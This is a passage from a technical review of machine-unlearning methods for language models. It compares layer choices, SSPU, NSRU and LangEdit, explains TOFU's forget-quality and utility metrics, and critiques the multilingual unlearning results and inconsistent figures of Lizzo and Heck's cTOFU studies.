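The chemistry scores of 0% to 2% call for the same caution as the collapsed German scores. They are far below what random guessing would give, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to chemistry questions. RMU could easily cause this because it scrambles the model's hidden states.

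### How well the layer rule holds up

Li and colleagues also tried two other models and two other unlearning methods. SLUG makes a single large change to one layer's attention matrices, and SimNPO trains the model to make the original answers less probable. Each cell gives average accuracy on chemistry, then on history and law:

| Model and method (chosen layer) | Before | Layer 2 or 3 | Chosen layer | Late layer |
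|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU (9) | 74.9 / 59.1 | 1.0 / 21.9 | 1.3 / 54.7 | 74.0 / 59.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SLUG (20) | 74.9 / 59.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 35.4 / 31.4 | 75.0 / 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimNPO (9) | 74.9 / 59.1 | 0.7 / 55.3 | 0.0 / 58.6 | 68.9 / 58.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, RMU (19) | 42.6 / 14.8 | 0.3 / 4.9 | 15.8 / 13.3 | 33.7 / 14.0 |
| BLOOM-7b1, RMU (5) | 14.3 / 7.8 | 0.4 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 6.4 | 12.9 / 7.9 |

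Using late layers consistently fails, but the damage from using early ones depends on the method. With SimNPO, layer 2 worked almost as well as layer 9.

The rule for choosing a layer also looks weak in Qwen, where it selected layers 19 to 24. Layer 12, outside that range, cut chemistry to 1.6% on average and left history and law at 11.7%, arguably a better result than at the chosen layer. Layer 23, labeled "late" in the Qwen row, is inside the range and mostly failed. BLOOM adds little evidence because it had barely learned the questions. SLUG's stated rule is to take the deepest qualifying layer, which would be layer 23 in Llama, but Li and colleagues used layer 20.

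They also compared MUTE with gradient ascent on all layers of Llama. A high learning rate cut chemistry to about 1% but also cut history and law to 20%, while a low one left chemistry at 56%. Because both the unlearning method and the layers differ, we can't tell from this comparison how much the choice of layer helped.

One of these runs used only Hindi data. Chemistry accuracy fell from 64% to 2% in Hindi and did not change in any other language, as one would expect from removing a Hindi residual. But Hindi accuracy on history and law also fell, from 23% to 11%, so at least part of the effect was general damage to the model's Hindi.

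The middle layers therefore seem the best place to start subspace removal, but CKA and LRDS cannot replace testing several layers. UNLEARN edits every layer, so restricting it to layers 8 to 23 of Llama would show whether editing the early layers contributes to the damage UNLEARN does in Hindi.

### SSPU: training guided by sparse-autoencoder features

SSPU, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, uses subspaces to guide training:

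1. Run the forget and retain data through the model and a sparse autoencoder, and measure how strongly each feature responds to each set.
2. Select the features most associated with the forget set. Their directions span the "relevant" subspace. The features that respond least to the forget set span the "irrelevant" one.
3. Train the model to move the forget set's hidden states towards a random vector in the irrelevant subspace, while keeping the retain set's hidden states close to their original values.
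4. Add a penalty for any part of the weight change that lies outside the relevant subspace.

The penalty discourages other changes but, unlike a projection, does not prevent them. The two subspaces may also overlap. Wang, Li and colleagues orthogonalize the relevant and irrelevant directions separately, which does not make one set orthogonal to the other, although they describe the irrelevant subspace as orthogonal to the relevant directions.

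They tested SSPU on Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, with multiple-choice questions about hacking from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. MMLU (exam questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K measured what the model kept:

| Accuracy (%) | Hacking (to forget) | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 37.59 | 56.83 | 49.20 | 43.75 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.14 | 50.94 | 46.39 | 0.76 |
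| Steering with one feature | 29.94 | 35.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 27.13 | 56.00 | 47.12 | 39.80 |
| SSPU | 23.91 | 55.55 | 48.47 | 42.08 |

RMU is the most informative method to compare with SSPU, because SSPU is essentially RMU with the two subspaces added. SSPU kept slightly more of the model's maths ability and truthfulness than RMU did. It also had a lower hacking score, but this is weak evidence that it removed more of the model's hacking ability, because both methods scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

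Steering did much worse. It subtracts a fixed multiple of one feature's direction from the hidden states, so it can overshoot, as repeated subtraction of T can. Projection would remove only as much of the direction as was present.

SSPU is worth considering for removing a broad topic from a model that already has a good sparse autoencoder. It is less suitable for removing a single fact, because it built its subspaces from 1,024 features in a model whose hidden states have only 2,304 entries. Using it on a multilingual model would also be a risk, because it trains layers 1 to 3, and RMU ruined Llama's German and Italian at about the same layers. Wang, Li and colleagues did not measure SSPU's effect on other languages.

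### NSRU: training that avoids the retain set's directions

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, impose a strict limit on the update. Their method, NSRU, trains a LoRA correction of the form

ΔW = sBA(I − UUᵀ)

where s is a fixed scale and the columns of U are the main directions of the retain set's inputs to that matrix. Because the projection acts before BA, the correction ignores any input that lies within those directions.

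Suppose the retain inputs in the example lie along (1, 0). NSRU can then change only the second column of W. It might change the rows of W from (3, 1) and (1, 2) to (3, 0) and (1, 2). The retain input (1, 0) still gives (3, 1), while a forget input along (0, 1) now gives (0, 2) instead of (1, 2).

The training objective makes the original answer to each forget question less probable, makes a polite refusal written by another model more probable, and preserves the answers to the retain questions. Ju and colleagues trained the attention matrices in the last 16 layers, using a rank of 64. They protected at most 128 directions per matrix, so more than 3,900 of the 4,096 input directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could still change.

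In the test of removing 5% of the TOFU authors, the model's score for reproducing the original answers fell from 0.957 to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, while model utility rose from 0.626 to 0.686. Forget quality was 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, far below the pass mark of 0.1. This measure compares the model with one that was never trained on these authors, and a model trained to avoid the true answers probably assigns them a lower probability than that one does. The low score therefore need not mean that the model retained the facts.

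The projection helped less than the retain term in the objective. Utility was 0.612 without the projection. With the projection but no retain term, utility was zero, and the score for answers about the remaining authors fell from 0.963 to 0.297. One likely reason is that Ju and colleagues estimated the protected directions from only the last token of each question, so the inputs at answer tokens could lie outside them.

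On WMDP's biology questions, NSRU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another open model, from 63.6% to 27.3%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. RMU reduced MMLU accuracy to 23.0% in the same test. But in the SSPU experiments, on a different model, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point, so Ju and colleagues may have used poor settings for RMU.

They also asked the edited model the biology questions in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and accuracy stayed between 24.4% and 24.7%. This is weak evidence that the forgetting carried over, because they don't report the model's scores in those languages before unlearning, and Zephyr may already have been close to guessing in some of them.

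NSRU suits a developer who wants the model to refuse certain questions and has good data on what to preserve. As with the other null-space methods, that data should cover every language the model supports.

### Keeping edits in different languages apart

Sun and colleagues use a null-space constraint to add facts in several languages. An edit in one language can damage earlier edits in another, so their method, LangEdit, updates the protected directions as it goes:

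1. Collect the inputs that the MLP's last matrix receives for all the facts edited so far, along with 100,000 inputs for existing facts from Wikipedia.
2. Find the directions that these inputs do not use, and let P be the projection onto them.
3. For the next batch of facts, put the inputs in the columns of K and the desired outputs in the columns of V. The difference between desired and current outputs is R = V − WK.
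4. Add the update ΔW = RKᵀP(KKᵀP + I)⁻¹ to W.

If k is the input for an earlier fact and lies entirely in the protected directions, then Pk = 0, so ΔWk = 0 and the output for that fact stays the same.

In the main test on Llama3-8B, Sun and colleagues edited 400 facts in each of six languages: English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. They compared LangEdit with AlphaEdit, which keeps the same protected directions throughout, and MEMIT, an older method without a null-space constraint:

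| Llama3-8B | Correct answers on edited facts (%) | Average score on four multilingual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 31.2 | 69.3 |
| MEMIT | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 60.6 |
| LangEdit | 82.5 | 66.2 |

The constraint seems to account for most of the improvement on edited facts. Updating it added only a small further gain there, but did more for general multilingual ability. The gains over AlphaEdit were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.4 points on edited facts and about one point on the multilingual tasks.

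LangEdit changes facts instead of removing them. It could presumably make a model answer "I don't know" when asked about an author, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. The method would suit cases where requests arrive one at a time in different languages and each edit must leave the previous ones intact.

This approach would be limited when languages share a representation. If an English question and its Hindi translation produced the same input to the matrix, protecting the English input would prevent any update to that matrix from changing the Hindi answer. If the inputs were only similar, the update would have to act through the small part of the Hindi input that differs from the English.

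### When to remove and when to train

Constrained training has practical advantages for a developer who only needs the model to stop giving certain answers. It can teach the model a sensible replacement, and it does not require an accurate estimate of where the fact is stored. Direct removal requires that estimate, but no further training after that.

The two-sided removal test requires removing the subspace directly, because training can produce the predicted pattern even when there is no language-specific residual to remove. Suppose a model stores an author's birthplace once, for all languages. A training update that protects English inputs could still teach the model to refuse the question in Hindi. The fact would then seem to disappear in Hindi and remain in English, as if the experimenter had removed a Hindi residual.

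## Measuring whether a removal is selective

If Lizzo and Heck are right, the two-sided removal test should give these results for three languages, with the target fact first in each cell and general ability second:

| Part removed | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subspace | Lost, kept | Lost, kept | Lost, kept |
| English residual | Lost, kept | Kept, kept | Kept, kept |
| Spanish residual | Kept, kept | Lost, kept | Kept, kept |
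| Hindi residual | Kept, kept | Kept, kept | Lost, kept |

Other hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | After removing the shared subspace | After removing the Hindi residual |
|---|---|---|
| Each language needs the shared part and its own residual | Fact lost everywhere | Fact lost in Hindi |
| The shared part is enough | Fact lost everywhere | No loss |
| Each language has its own copy of the fact | No loss | Fact lost in Hindi |
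| Each language can use either part | No loss | No loss |
| The removed part does more general work | Fact and ability lost everywhere | Fact and ability lost in Hindi |

Removing only the shared part or only the language-specific part cannot distinguish all the ways a model might store a fact. For example, if the model loses the fact in Hindi when the Hindi residual is removed, it might have a separate Hindi copy that shares nothing with English. If neither removal has any effect, the experimenter should remove both parts together, because either one alone may be enough to produce the answer.

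It also helps to test the model on similar facts that it should keep. Suppose removing the Hindi residual cuts accuracy on the target facts from 90% to 20% in Hindi, but only from 95% to 90% in English. The edit appears selective by language, but if Hindi accuracy on facts about other invented authors also falls from 90% to 30%, it has mostly removed the model's ability to answer this type of question in Hindi.

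### The TOFU benchmark

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write the questions and answers about the 200 invented authors in *TOFU*. When GPT-4 chose the details, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and the book titles kept repeating words such as "echoes" and "shadows". A model could guess these details without having learned them, so for the final version the researchers assigned each author a birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

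The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total), which gives 40, 200 or 400 questions. The comparison model, called "retain-only", was not trained on these authors.

### How forget quality works

Maini and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model assigns to wrong and right answers. For each question, they use a paraphrase of the right answer, because the exact wording from training may have an inflated probability. They also use five wrong answers in the same form, such as one that gives an author's genre as romance instead of historical fiction. The Truth Ratio is

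R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(right answer)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens. If the adjusted probability is 0.6 for the right answer and 0.15 on average for the wrong ones, R is 0.25. A model that knows nothing about the author should usually have a ratio closer to 1.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the edited model's Truth Ratios on the forget set with those of the retain-only model. For every value x, it takes the share of questions on which each model's ratio is at most x. The largest difference between the two shares is the gap, D. For example, if 60% of one model's ratios and 30% of the other's are at most 0.5, then D is at least 0.3. For n questions, the formula in the TOFU paper gives a p-value of about

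p = 2 exp(−nD²)

This p-value is the forget quality.

Forget quality is a p-value from comparing the unlearned model with the retain-only model. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines it this way, and Lizzo and Heck correctly named the retain-only model as the reference in October 2026. In January 2026, they had described the comparison as being with the "original model". If that meant the model before unlearning, a high p-value would show that the edit had changed almost nothing. Their results rule out this reading, because comparing the unedited model with itself would give a p-value of 1, and they list 0.00127 for the unedited model on the 1% set.

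Lizzo and Heck attribute their p-value threshold of 0.1 to TOFU, but that paper, by Maini and colleagues, uses 0.05. The higher threshold is stricter because a method passes when its p-value is above the threshold. FLAT, a training-based method, failed at 0.1 with scores between 0.069 and 0.084 in English on three multilingual models. At 0.05 it would have passed on all three, with slightly higher utility than UNLEARN. But it would still have failed by a wide margin when Lizzo and Heck unlearned in English and tested in Spanish, or the reverse.

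### Why a high p-value is weak evidence

Forget quality depends on the number of questions as well as on the difference between the models. Rearranging the formula gives the approximate gap behind each of Lizzo and Heck's scores for the unedited Llama 3:

| Forget set | Questions | p-value | Gap D | Gap at which p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.00127 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 200 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.42 | 0.12 |
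| 10% | 400 | 1.8 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The p-value is much smaller on the 10% set, even though the gap is also smaller. (Elsewhere in the same paper, the 10% score is 2.37 × 10⁻¹⁵, which implies a gap of 0.29.) An edited model with a gap of 0.15 would pass with 40 questions, with a p-value of about 0.8, but fail with 400, with a p-value of about 0.0002. Scores from different forget sets are therefore not comparable.

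Small differences can also decide whether a model passes. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English with a gap of about 0.07 and failed in Hindi with a gap of about 0.10. In both languages it was much closer to the retain-only model than "pass" and "fail" suggest.

A low forget quality does not prove that the model knows the facts, either. Maini and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B before it had seen any TOFU data, and its forget quality was 0.165 on the 1% set, 0.0297 on the 5% set and 0.0031 on the 10% set. The last two scores are below their threshold, although the model had never learned about the authors in those sets. It had also not learned about the other authors or the style of the answers, which probably made its Truth Ratios differ from those of the retain-only model.

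The score also depends on which wording of the right answer the test uses. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality on the 1% set, measured with paraphrased answers, improved but not enough to pass, and the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases, forget quality was far worse.

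An alternative metric, FADE, samples 100 answers to each question from both the edited model and the retain-only model, then measures how much the two models' probabilities for those answers differ. The difference caused by training randomness alone gives a more meaningful target than a p-value threshold. By this measure, several standard methods left models further from the retain-only model than they were before unlearning.

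The two-sided test could use the gap D in the same way. An experimenter would train several retain-only models with different random seeds, measure the gaps between them in each language, and check whether the edited model's gap falls within that range.

### What model utility includes

Maini and colleagues calculate model utility from nine numbers, taking three measures on each of three sets of questions. The sets cover the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general world facts. The measures are the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one (ROUGE), and 1 minus the Truth Ratio (set to zero if negative).

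Utility is the harmonic mean of these numbers, which gives extra weight to low values. If eight of them are 0.8 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45. If any of them is zero, utility is zero.

This combined score can hide the distinction that the two-sided test is meant to make. Three of the nine numbers concern the other invented authors, so the utility score in Hindi could fall because the edit removed knowledge of those authors, even if the model's Hindi were otherwise unchanged. The three sets of questions should therefore have separate scores.

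Comparing raw scores between languages is also risky. An answer with a total probability of 0.0001 has an adjusted probability of 0.1 if it contains four tokens, but 0.32 if the model splits it into eight, as could happen in a less common script. ROUGE works poorly in languages where words take many forms, so Farashah and colleagues left it out of their ten-language version of TOFU. Dividing each language's score by its own score before the edit, as Lizzo and Heck do, reduces these problems but does not remove them.

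### How cTOFU tests other languages

Lizzo and Heck's cTOFU contains seven versions of TOFU: English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi, Chinese, romanized Hindi, and romanized Chinese. All seven keep the original division into forget and retain sets. Lizzo and Heck used the 10% forget set for their main experiments because it was the hardest to unlearn.

To check the translations, fluent bilingual reviewers read 400 random examples in each version. An example passed if it preserved the author's identity, the facts and the correct answer. Lizzo and Heck also used COMET-Kiwi, a model that estimates translation quality without a reference translation:

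| Version | Human pass rate | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 99.25% | 0.8858 |
| Spanish | 98.75% | 0.8818 |
| Hindi | 96.5% | 0.8769 |
| Chinese | 95.5% | 0.8610 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 94.25% | Not scored |
| Chinese, Latin letters | 93.25% | Not scored |

These translations are good enough to detect large effects, but errors could change a result near the threshold. If 3.5% of the Hindi questions are faulty, they could shift each model's distribution of Truth Ratios by up to 0.035. After unlearning in English, the gap in Hindi is 0.10, which is only 0.01 from the 0.09 needed to pass. The Truth Ratio also requires translated paraphrases and wrong answers, and Lizzo and Heck don't say whether the reviewers checked those.

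### Scoring a fact across languages

In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each fact across several languages at once. They wrote 19 questions about each of 200 invented people and translated them from English into nine other languages. They translated the results back into English and revised the translations until a human reviewer confirmed that the meaning matched. People's names stayed in Latin letters in every language. This prevents inconsistent spellings but also gives the model the same cue in every language, which may make facts transfer more easily.

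Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on a set of facts in eight languages, and some of those facts were then unlearned in the same eight. Two more languages, Afrikaans and Spanish, were used only for testing. The model's answers were translated into English, and GPT-4o-mini judged them by comparing them with the correct answers.

Each fact has a forgetting score, which is 1 minus the share of languages in which the model answers correctly. If the model still answers in two of eight languages, the score is 0.75. The Knowledge Separability Score measures how well these scores distinguish the facts to forget from the facts to keep, in two ways:

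- The ROC version is the probability that a random fact from the forget set has a higher forgetting score than a random fact from the retain set. Chance is 0.5.
- The precision–recall version measures how far the facts with the highest forgetting scores really belong to the forget set. Chance is about 0.01 when the forget set is 1% of the data.

| 1% forget set | ROC, eight trained languages | ROC, two held-out languages | Precision–recall, trained | Precision–recall, held-out |
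|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Pruning | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, matched NPO on the ROC version in the trained languages but did far worse on the precision–recall version. The 1% forget set has 38 facts, compared with 3,762 to keep, so wrongly removing 5% of those 3,762 would mean losing 188 facts. The precision–recall version is much more sensitive to this kind of damage than the ROC version.

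The Knowledge Persistence Score is the share of the facts a model fails to answer in one language that it still answers in others. After NPO, the average score among the trained languages was 0.15 for the 1% forget set, 0.37 for the 3% set and 0.31 for the 5% set. From trained to held-out languages, the averages for the same sets were 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15.

The persistence score counts a fact as forgotten if the model answers wrongly after unlearning, even if it also answered wrongly before. The model may never have known many of the facts in the held-out languages, so the lower persistence in Afrikaans and Spanish does not show that unlearning worked better there. Not knowing these facts would also make them harder to separate. Restricting both scores to facts that the model answered correctly before unlearning would fix this.

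Persistence would suit the two-sided test well. Removing the shared subspace should give persistence close to zero between every pair of languages. Removing the Hindi residual should give high persistence from Hindi to English, because the model should still recall in English the facts it has lost in Hindi. Separability across all the languages would be misleading for the Hindi removal, since a fact lost in only one of eight languages has a forgetting score of 0.125.

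### Controls for the two-sided test

Even the expected pattern could have causes other than shared and language-specific storage of the facts. Five controls would rule out the main ones:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Remove a random subspace of equal size and norm | Any edit this large would have the same effect |
| Remove subspaces estimated from unrelated facts in the same languages | The directions carry the question format or the effects of fine-tuning in general |
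| Repeat the experiment with different random seeds | The result is an accident of one training run |
| Leave one language out when estimating the shared subspace, then test it | The "shared" subspace is a collection of each language's own directions |
| Measure ability in each language apart from the target facts | The edit damaged the language itself |

The random control should match the real edit in the size of the change to the weights, as well as in the number of directions removed. In the first worked example, the target direction has 25 of the matrix's total energy of 26, while a random direction in the plane has 13 on average, so projecting out the random direction usually changes the weights less. A fairer control subtracts a random matrix with the same rank and singular values as the change made by the real edit. This control is especially important for forget quality, because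 Zhai and colleagues passed the test with a random vector.

For the unrelated-facts control, the experimenter could estimate subspaces from a different group of invented authors. Removing those subspaces should leave the target facts intact. If it also damages the target facts, the original result is weak evidence of where those facts are.

Projection gives the same result every time for a given model and subspace, so repeating only the removal doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, studied this problem mainly in image classifiers. With one deterministic method, accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points between training runs, but repeating the unlearning on the same model changed nothing. They found the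 same problem in language models.

If an experimenter trains I models and runs the unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average result is

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

If the standard deviation is 4 points between training runs and 2 points between unlearning runs, ten unlearning runs on one model leave an uncertainty of about 4 points in the average. Two unlearning runs on each of five separately trained models reduce it to 1.9. Lanyon and colleagues trained a small Llama model on TOFU in about ten minutes, so several training runs should be practical. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually report.

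Papers should also publish a score for each run. UNLEARN's forget quality of 0.296 on the 1% set cannot come from a single test with 40 questions, because the nearest possible p-values are 0.266 and 0.405. It may be an average over several runs, some of which could have failed. With the seven versions of cTOFU, the prediction requires 14 passes, seven after removing the shared subspace and one for each residual. But even if every edit matched the retain-only model perfectly, about one in ten tests would fall below 0.1 by chance.

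Leaving a language out of the estimate tests whether the shared subspace is really shared. Suppose the model stores a fact along e₁ for English, e₂ for Hindi and e₃ for Italian. A faulty estimate from English and Hindi might include both e₁ and e₂. Removing them would make the model forget the fact in both languages, as the hypothesis predicts, but not in Italian. For a strict test, the model should have learned the facts in the held-out language too, so that it could have stored a separate copy. That language should also differ in family and script from the others. Hwang and colleagues held out Afrikaans and Spanish, which are both Indo-European and use the Latin script, like English and German in their training set.

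The last control requires text unrelated to TOFU. Farashah and colleagues used perplexity, which can reveal damage that questions about invented authors would miss. Comprehension questions in each language would also show whether the model can still understand a question and give a usable answer.

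## What happened when shared and language-specific parts of a fact were removed

Lizzo and Heck appear to be the only researchers to have run both halves of the removal test. They reported it in January 2026, at the end of a larger study of how seven unlearning methods behave across languages, and repeated the main results in October. They base their case for an interlingua partly on the larger study, which can also be used to check the removals.

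### Models and methods

Most of the results come from three multilingual models: Llama 3 8B, Aya-23 8B, and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8×7B. Lizzo and Heck also tested two older models with little or no multilingual training, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and two newer ones, Llama 4 Scout and Magistral Small. They didn't test the Llama models in Chinese or Mistral AI's models in Hindi, so Aya-23 is the only model with results for all seven versions of cTOFU.

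Six of the methods continue training the model:

- **Gradient ascent** makes the true answers in the forget set less probable.
- **Gradient difference** does the same while training the model to keep its answers to the retain set.
- **KL minimization** combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on the retain set.
- **Preference optimization** trains the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer.
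- **NPO** penalizes the true answer, but more and more gently as that answer becomes less probable.
- **FLAT** trains the model to favour an acceptable substitute over the true answer, using a statistical measure of the difference between the two.

Lizzo and Heck (2025) invented the seventh method, UNLEARN, so they had a stake in the comparison. The other methods' scores depend on how carefully Lizzo and Heck tuned them, and neither of their 2026 papers lists the training settings.

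### Seven methods in English and Spanish

The next table gives the main comparison on Llama 3, with the 10% forget set. Each arrow points from the unlearning language to the testing language. Each cell gives model utility, then forget quality, which has a pass mark of 0.1.

| Method | English → English | English → Spanish | Spanish → English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.623 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.592 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.623 / <10⁻¹⁰ |
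| Gradient ascent | 0 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0 / <10⁻¹⁰ |
| KL minimization | 0 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.048 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0 / <10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gradient difference | 0.587 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.048 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.114 / <10⁻¹⁰ |
| Preference optimization | 0.536 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.051 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.103 / <10⁻¹⁰ |
| NPO | 0.230 / 0.029 | 0.094 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.117 / <10⁻¹⁰ |
| FLAT | 0.610 / 0.084 | 0.417 / <10⁻¹⁰ | 0.312 / <10⁻¹⁰ |
| UNLEARN | 0.605 / 0.257 | 0.511 / 0.197 | 0.548 / 0.182 |

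Only UNLEARN passed any of the three tests. Within English, FLAT failed only narrowly, while NPO did worse and also reduced the model's utility by 63%. On smaller forget sets, NPO had much higher forget quality than UNLEARN (0.787 against 0.296 on the 1% set, and 0.631 against 0.315 on the 5% set). But NPO also lowered utility on those sets, to 0.46 and 0.23 respectively, while UNLEARN kept it at 0.61.

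UNLEARN's advantage was far larger when unlearning was done in one language and tested in the other. With FLAT, unlearning in English removed little of the targeted knowledge from Llama 3 in Spanish. By the formula given earlier, the gap between its Truth Ratios and those of the retain-only model shrank only from about 0.27 to 0.26, but the model lost 29% of its Spanish utility. In Mixtral and Aya-23, UNLEARN was also the only method whose effect transferred from English to Spanish or from Spanish to English.

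In Llama 2 and Mistral, no method passed any test that involved Spanish. UNLEARN failed even when Lizzo and Heck used Spanish for both unlearning and testing. They attribute this to the models' weak Spanish. That could explain the result for Llama 2, whose Spanish utility was only 0.05 before unlearning. But Mistral's was about 0.65, almost the same as in English, so its failure needs another explanation.

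### UNLEARN across more languages

Lizzo and Heck then used UNLEARN in one language at a time and tested the result in all the others. These are the forget-quality scores for Llama 3:

| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi, Latin letters | Hindi, native script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.0396 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.0354 | 0.0001 |
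| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.0137 | 0.0002 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.112 | 0.0716 | 0.0517 | 0.187 | 0.153 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.00165 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.0896 | 0.154 |

Every test within the same version passed, and so did every test between English, Spanish and Italian. But only nine of the 20 tests between different versions passed. In Aya-23, 12 of 34 passed.

The January paper concludes that UNLEARN achieves "reliable" forgetting across languages. But in October, Lizzo and Heck used the same scores to argue that successful forgetting in one language is poor evidence that the information is inaccessible in others, an interpretation that fits the table better.

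Where unlearning failed, it still narrowed the gap. Unlearning in native-script Hindi reduced the gap in English from about 0.29 to 0.13, and unlearning in English reduced the gap in native-script Hindi from 0.31 to 0.10. Even a perfect edit would typically leave a gap of about 0.06 by chance. Unlearning in English therefore removed most of the gap above that level, and unlearning in Hindi removed more than half.

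Some of this apparent forgetting could be damage to the model's language ability. A model with damaged Hindi may no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which could make it resemble a model that never knew the right answers.

### The effect of script

Writing Hindi in Latin letters made a large difference. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in romanized Hindi but failed in the native script. When the unlearning was done in Hindi and tested in English, romanized Hindi passed with a score of 0.112, while native-script Hindi scored 0.00165. The language is the same in each comparison, so the difference must come from the script and how the model splits it into tokens.

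Aya-23 behaved similarly. After unlearning in English, it scored 0.149 in romanized Hindi and 0.0398 in the native script. For Chinese, the scores were 0.153 and 0.0457.

Lizzo and Heck conclude that the languages share a representation of meaning and that each script adds something of its own. Overlapping tokens could also explain the pattern, because English and romanized Hindi use the same letters and spell the authors' names similarly. An edit that responds to those tokens could affect both versions even if the model has no shared representation of what the questions mean.

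Transfer within Hindi is harder to explain by shared tokens. Unlearning in romanized Hindi passed when tested in the native script in both Llama 3 (0.153) and Aya-23 (0.178), and did much better there than unlearning in English. The two versions of Hindi share few tokens but have the same words and grammar. This suggests that the edit removed something common to both scripts, though it could be specific to Hindi.

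### Unlearning in all versions but one

In another experiment, Lizzo and Heck unlearned the facts in all the available versions of cTOFU except one, then tested the model in that one. They report an improvement over unlearning in a single other language for every held-out version. The forget-quality scores for Aya-23 are less uniform:

| Held-out version | Joint unlearning | Best single other version | Unlearning in the tested version |
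|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.285 | 0.229 (Italian) | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.165 | 0.248 (English) | 0.272 |
| Italian | 0.276 | 0.263 (English) | 0.291 |
| Hindi | 0.201 | 0.178 (romanized Hindi) | 0.194 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.200 | 0.156 (Hindi) | 0.210 |
| Chinese | 0.124 | 0.116 (romanized Chinese) | 0.124 |
| Chinese, Latin letters | 0.138 | 0.153 (English) | 0.184 |

Joint unlearning always beat the average result from unlearning in a single version, but not always the best one. For Spanish, unlearning in English alone did clearly better. Joint unlearning beat the best single version for all five held-out versions in Llama 4 and for four of five in Magistral, where the fifth differed by 0.001. It passed in all 17 cases across the three models, so it is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which language will transfer best.

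Lizzo and Heck see these results as further evidence for an interlingua, because unlearning in several languages seems to give better access to whatever they share. But every held-out version had a close relative among the versions used for unlearning. English, Spanish and Italian each had the other two. Native-script Hindi and Chinese had their romanized versions, unless Lizzo and Heck excluded those too, which they don't mention. A harder test would be to unlearn only in English, Spanish and Italian, then test in native-script Hindi.

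### Newer models and conflicting figures

Lizzo and Heck report that unlearning across languages works better in newer models. The newer models did keep more of their utility. After unlearning in English, Magistral kept 96% of its Italian utility, compared with 80% for Mixtral. Llama 4 kept 78% of its Hindi utility, compared with 69% for Llama 3.

The gains in forgetting are less clear. Most scores were higher for Llama 4 than for Llama 3, but the number of passes between different versions stayed at nine out of 20. After unlearning in English, the romanized Hindi score fell from 0.174 on Llama 3, a pass, to 0.0954 on Llama 4, a narrow fail. Llama 4 Scout also has 109 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama 3, so any improvement could come from its size.

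Several numbers in the January paper also conflict or match too closely:

- **Mixtral has two sets of scores for the same tests.** Its forget quality from English to English is 0.334 in two tables and 0.215 in two others. The scores for English to Spanish, Spanish to English and Spanish to Spanish also differ, although all of them pass. The October paper uses 0.215.
- **One Llama 4 result either passes or fails.** After unlearning in romanized Hindi, its forget quality in native-script Hindi is 0.285 in one table but 0.085 in two others. The higher number would raise its total from nine passes to ten.
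- **Gradient difference gives nearly the same results on two different models.** From English to Spanish, utility is 0.0587 for Mixtral and 0.0589 for Aya-23, and the p-values are 8.92 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 8.94 × 10⁻¹⁹. In the other two tests that involve Spanish, the models' utilities are identical to four decimal places.
- **Magistral's scores follow Mixtral's exactly.** In all nine tests among English, Spanish and Italian, Magistral's forget quality is exactly 0.010 higher.

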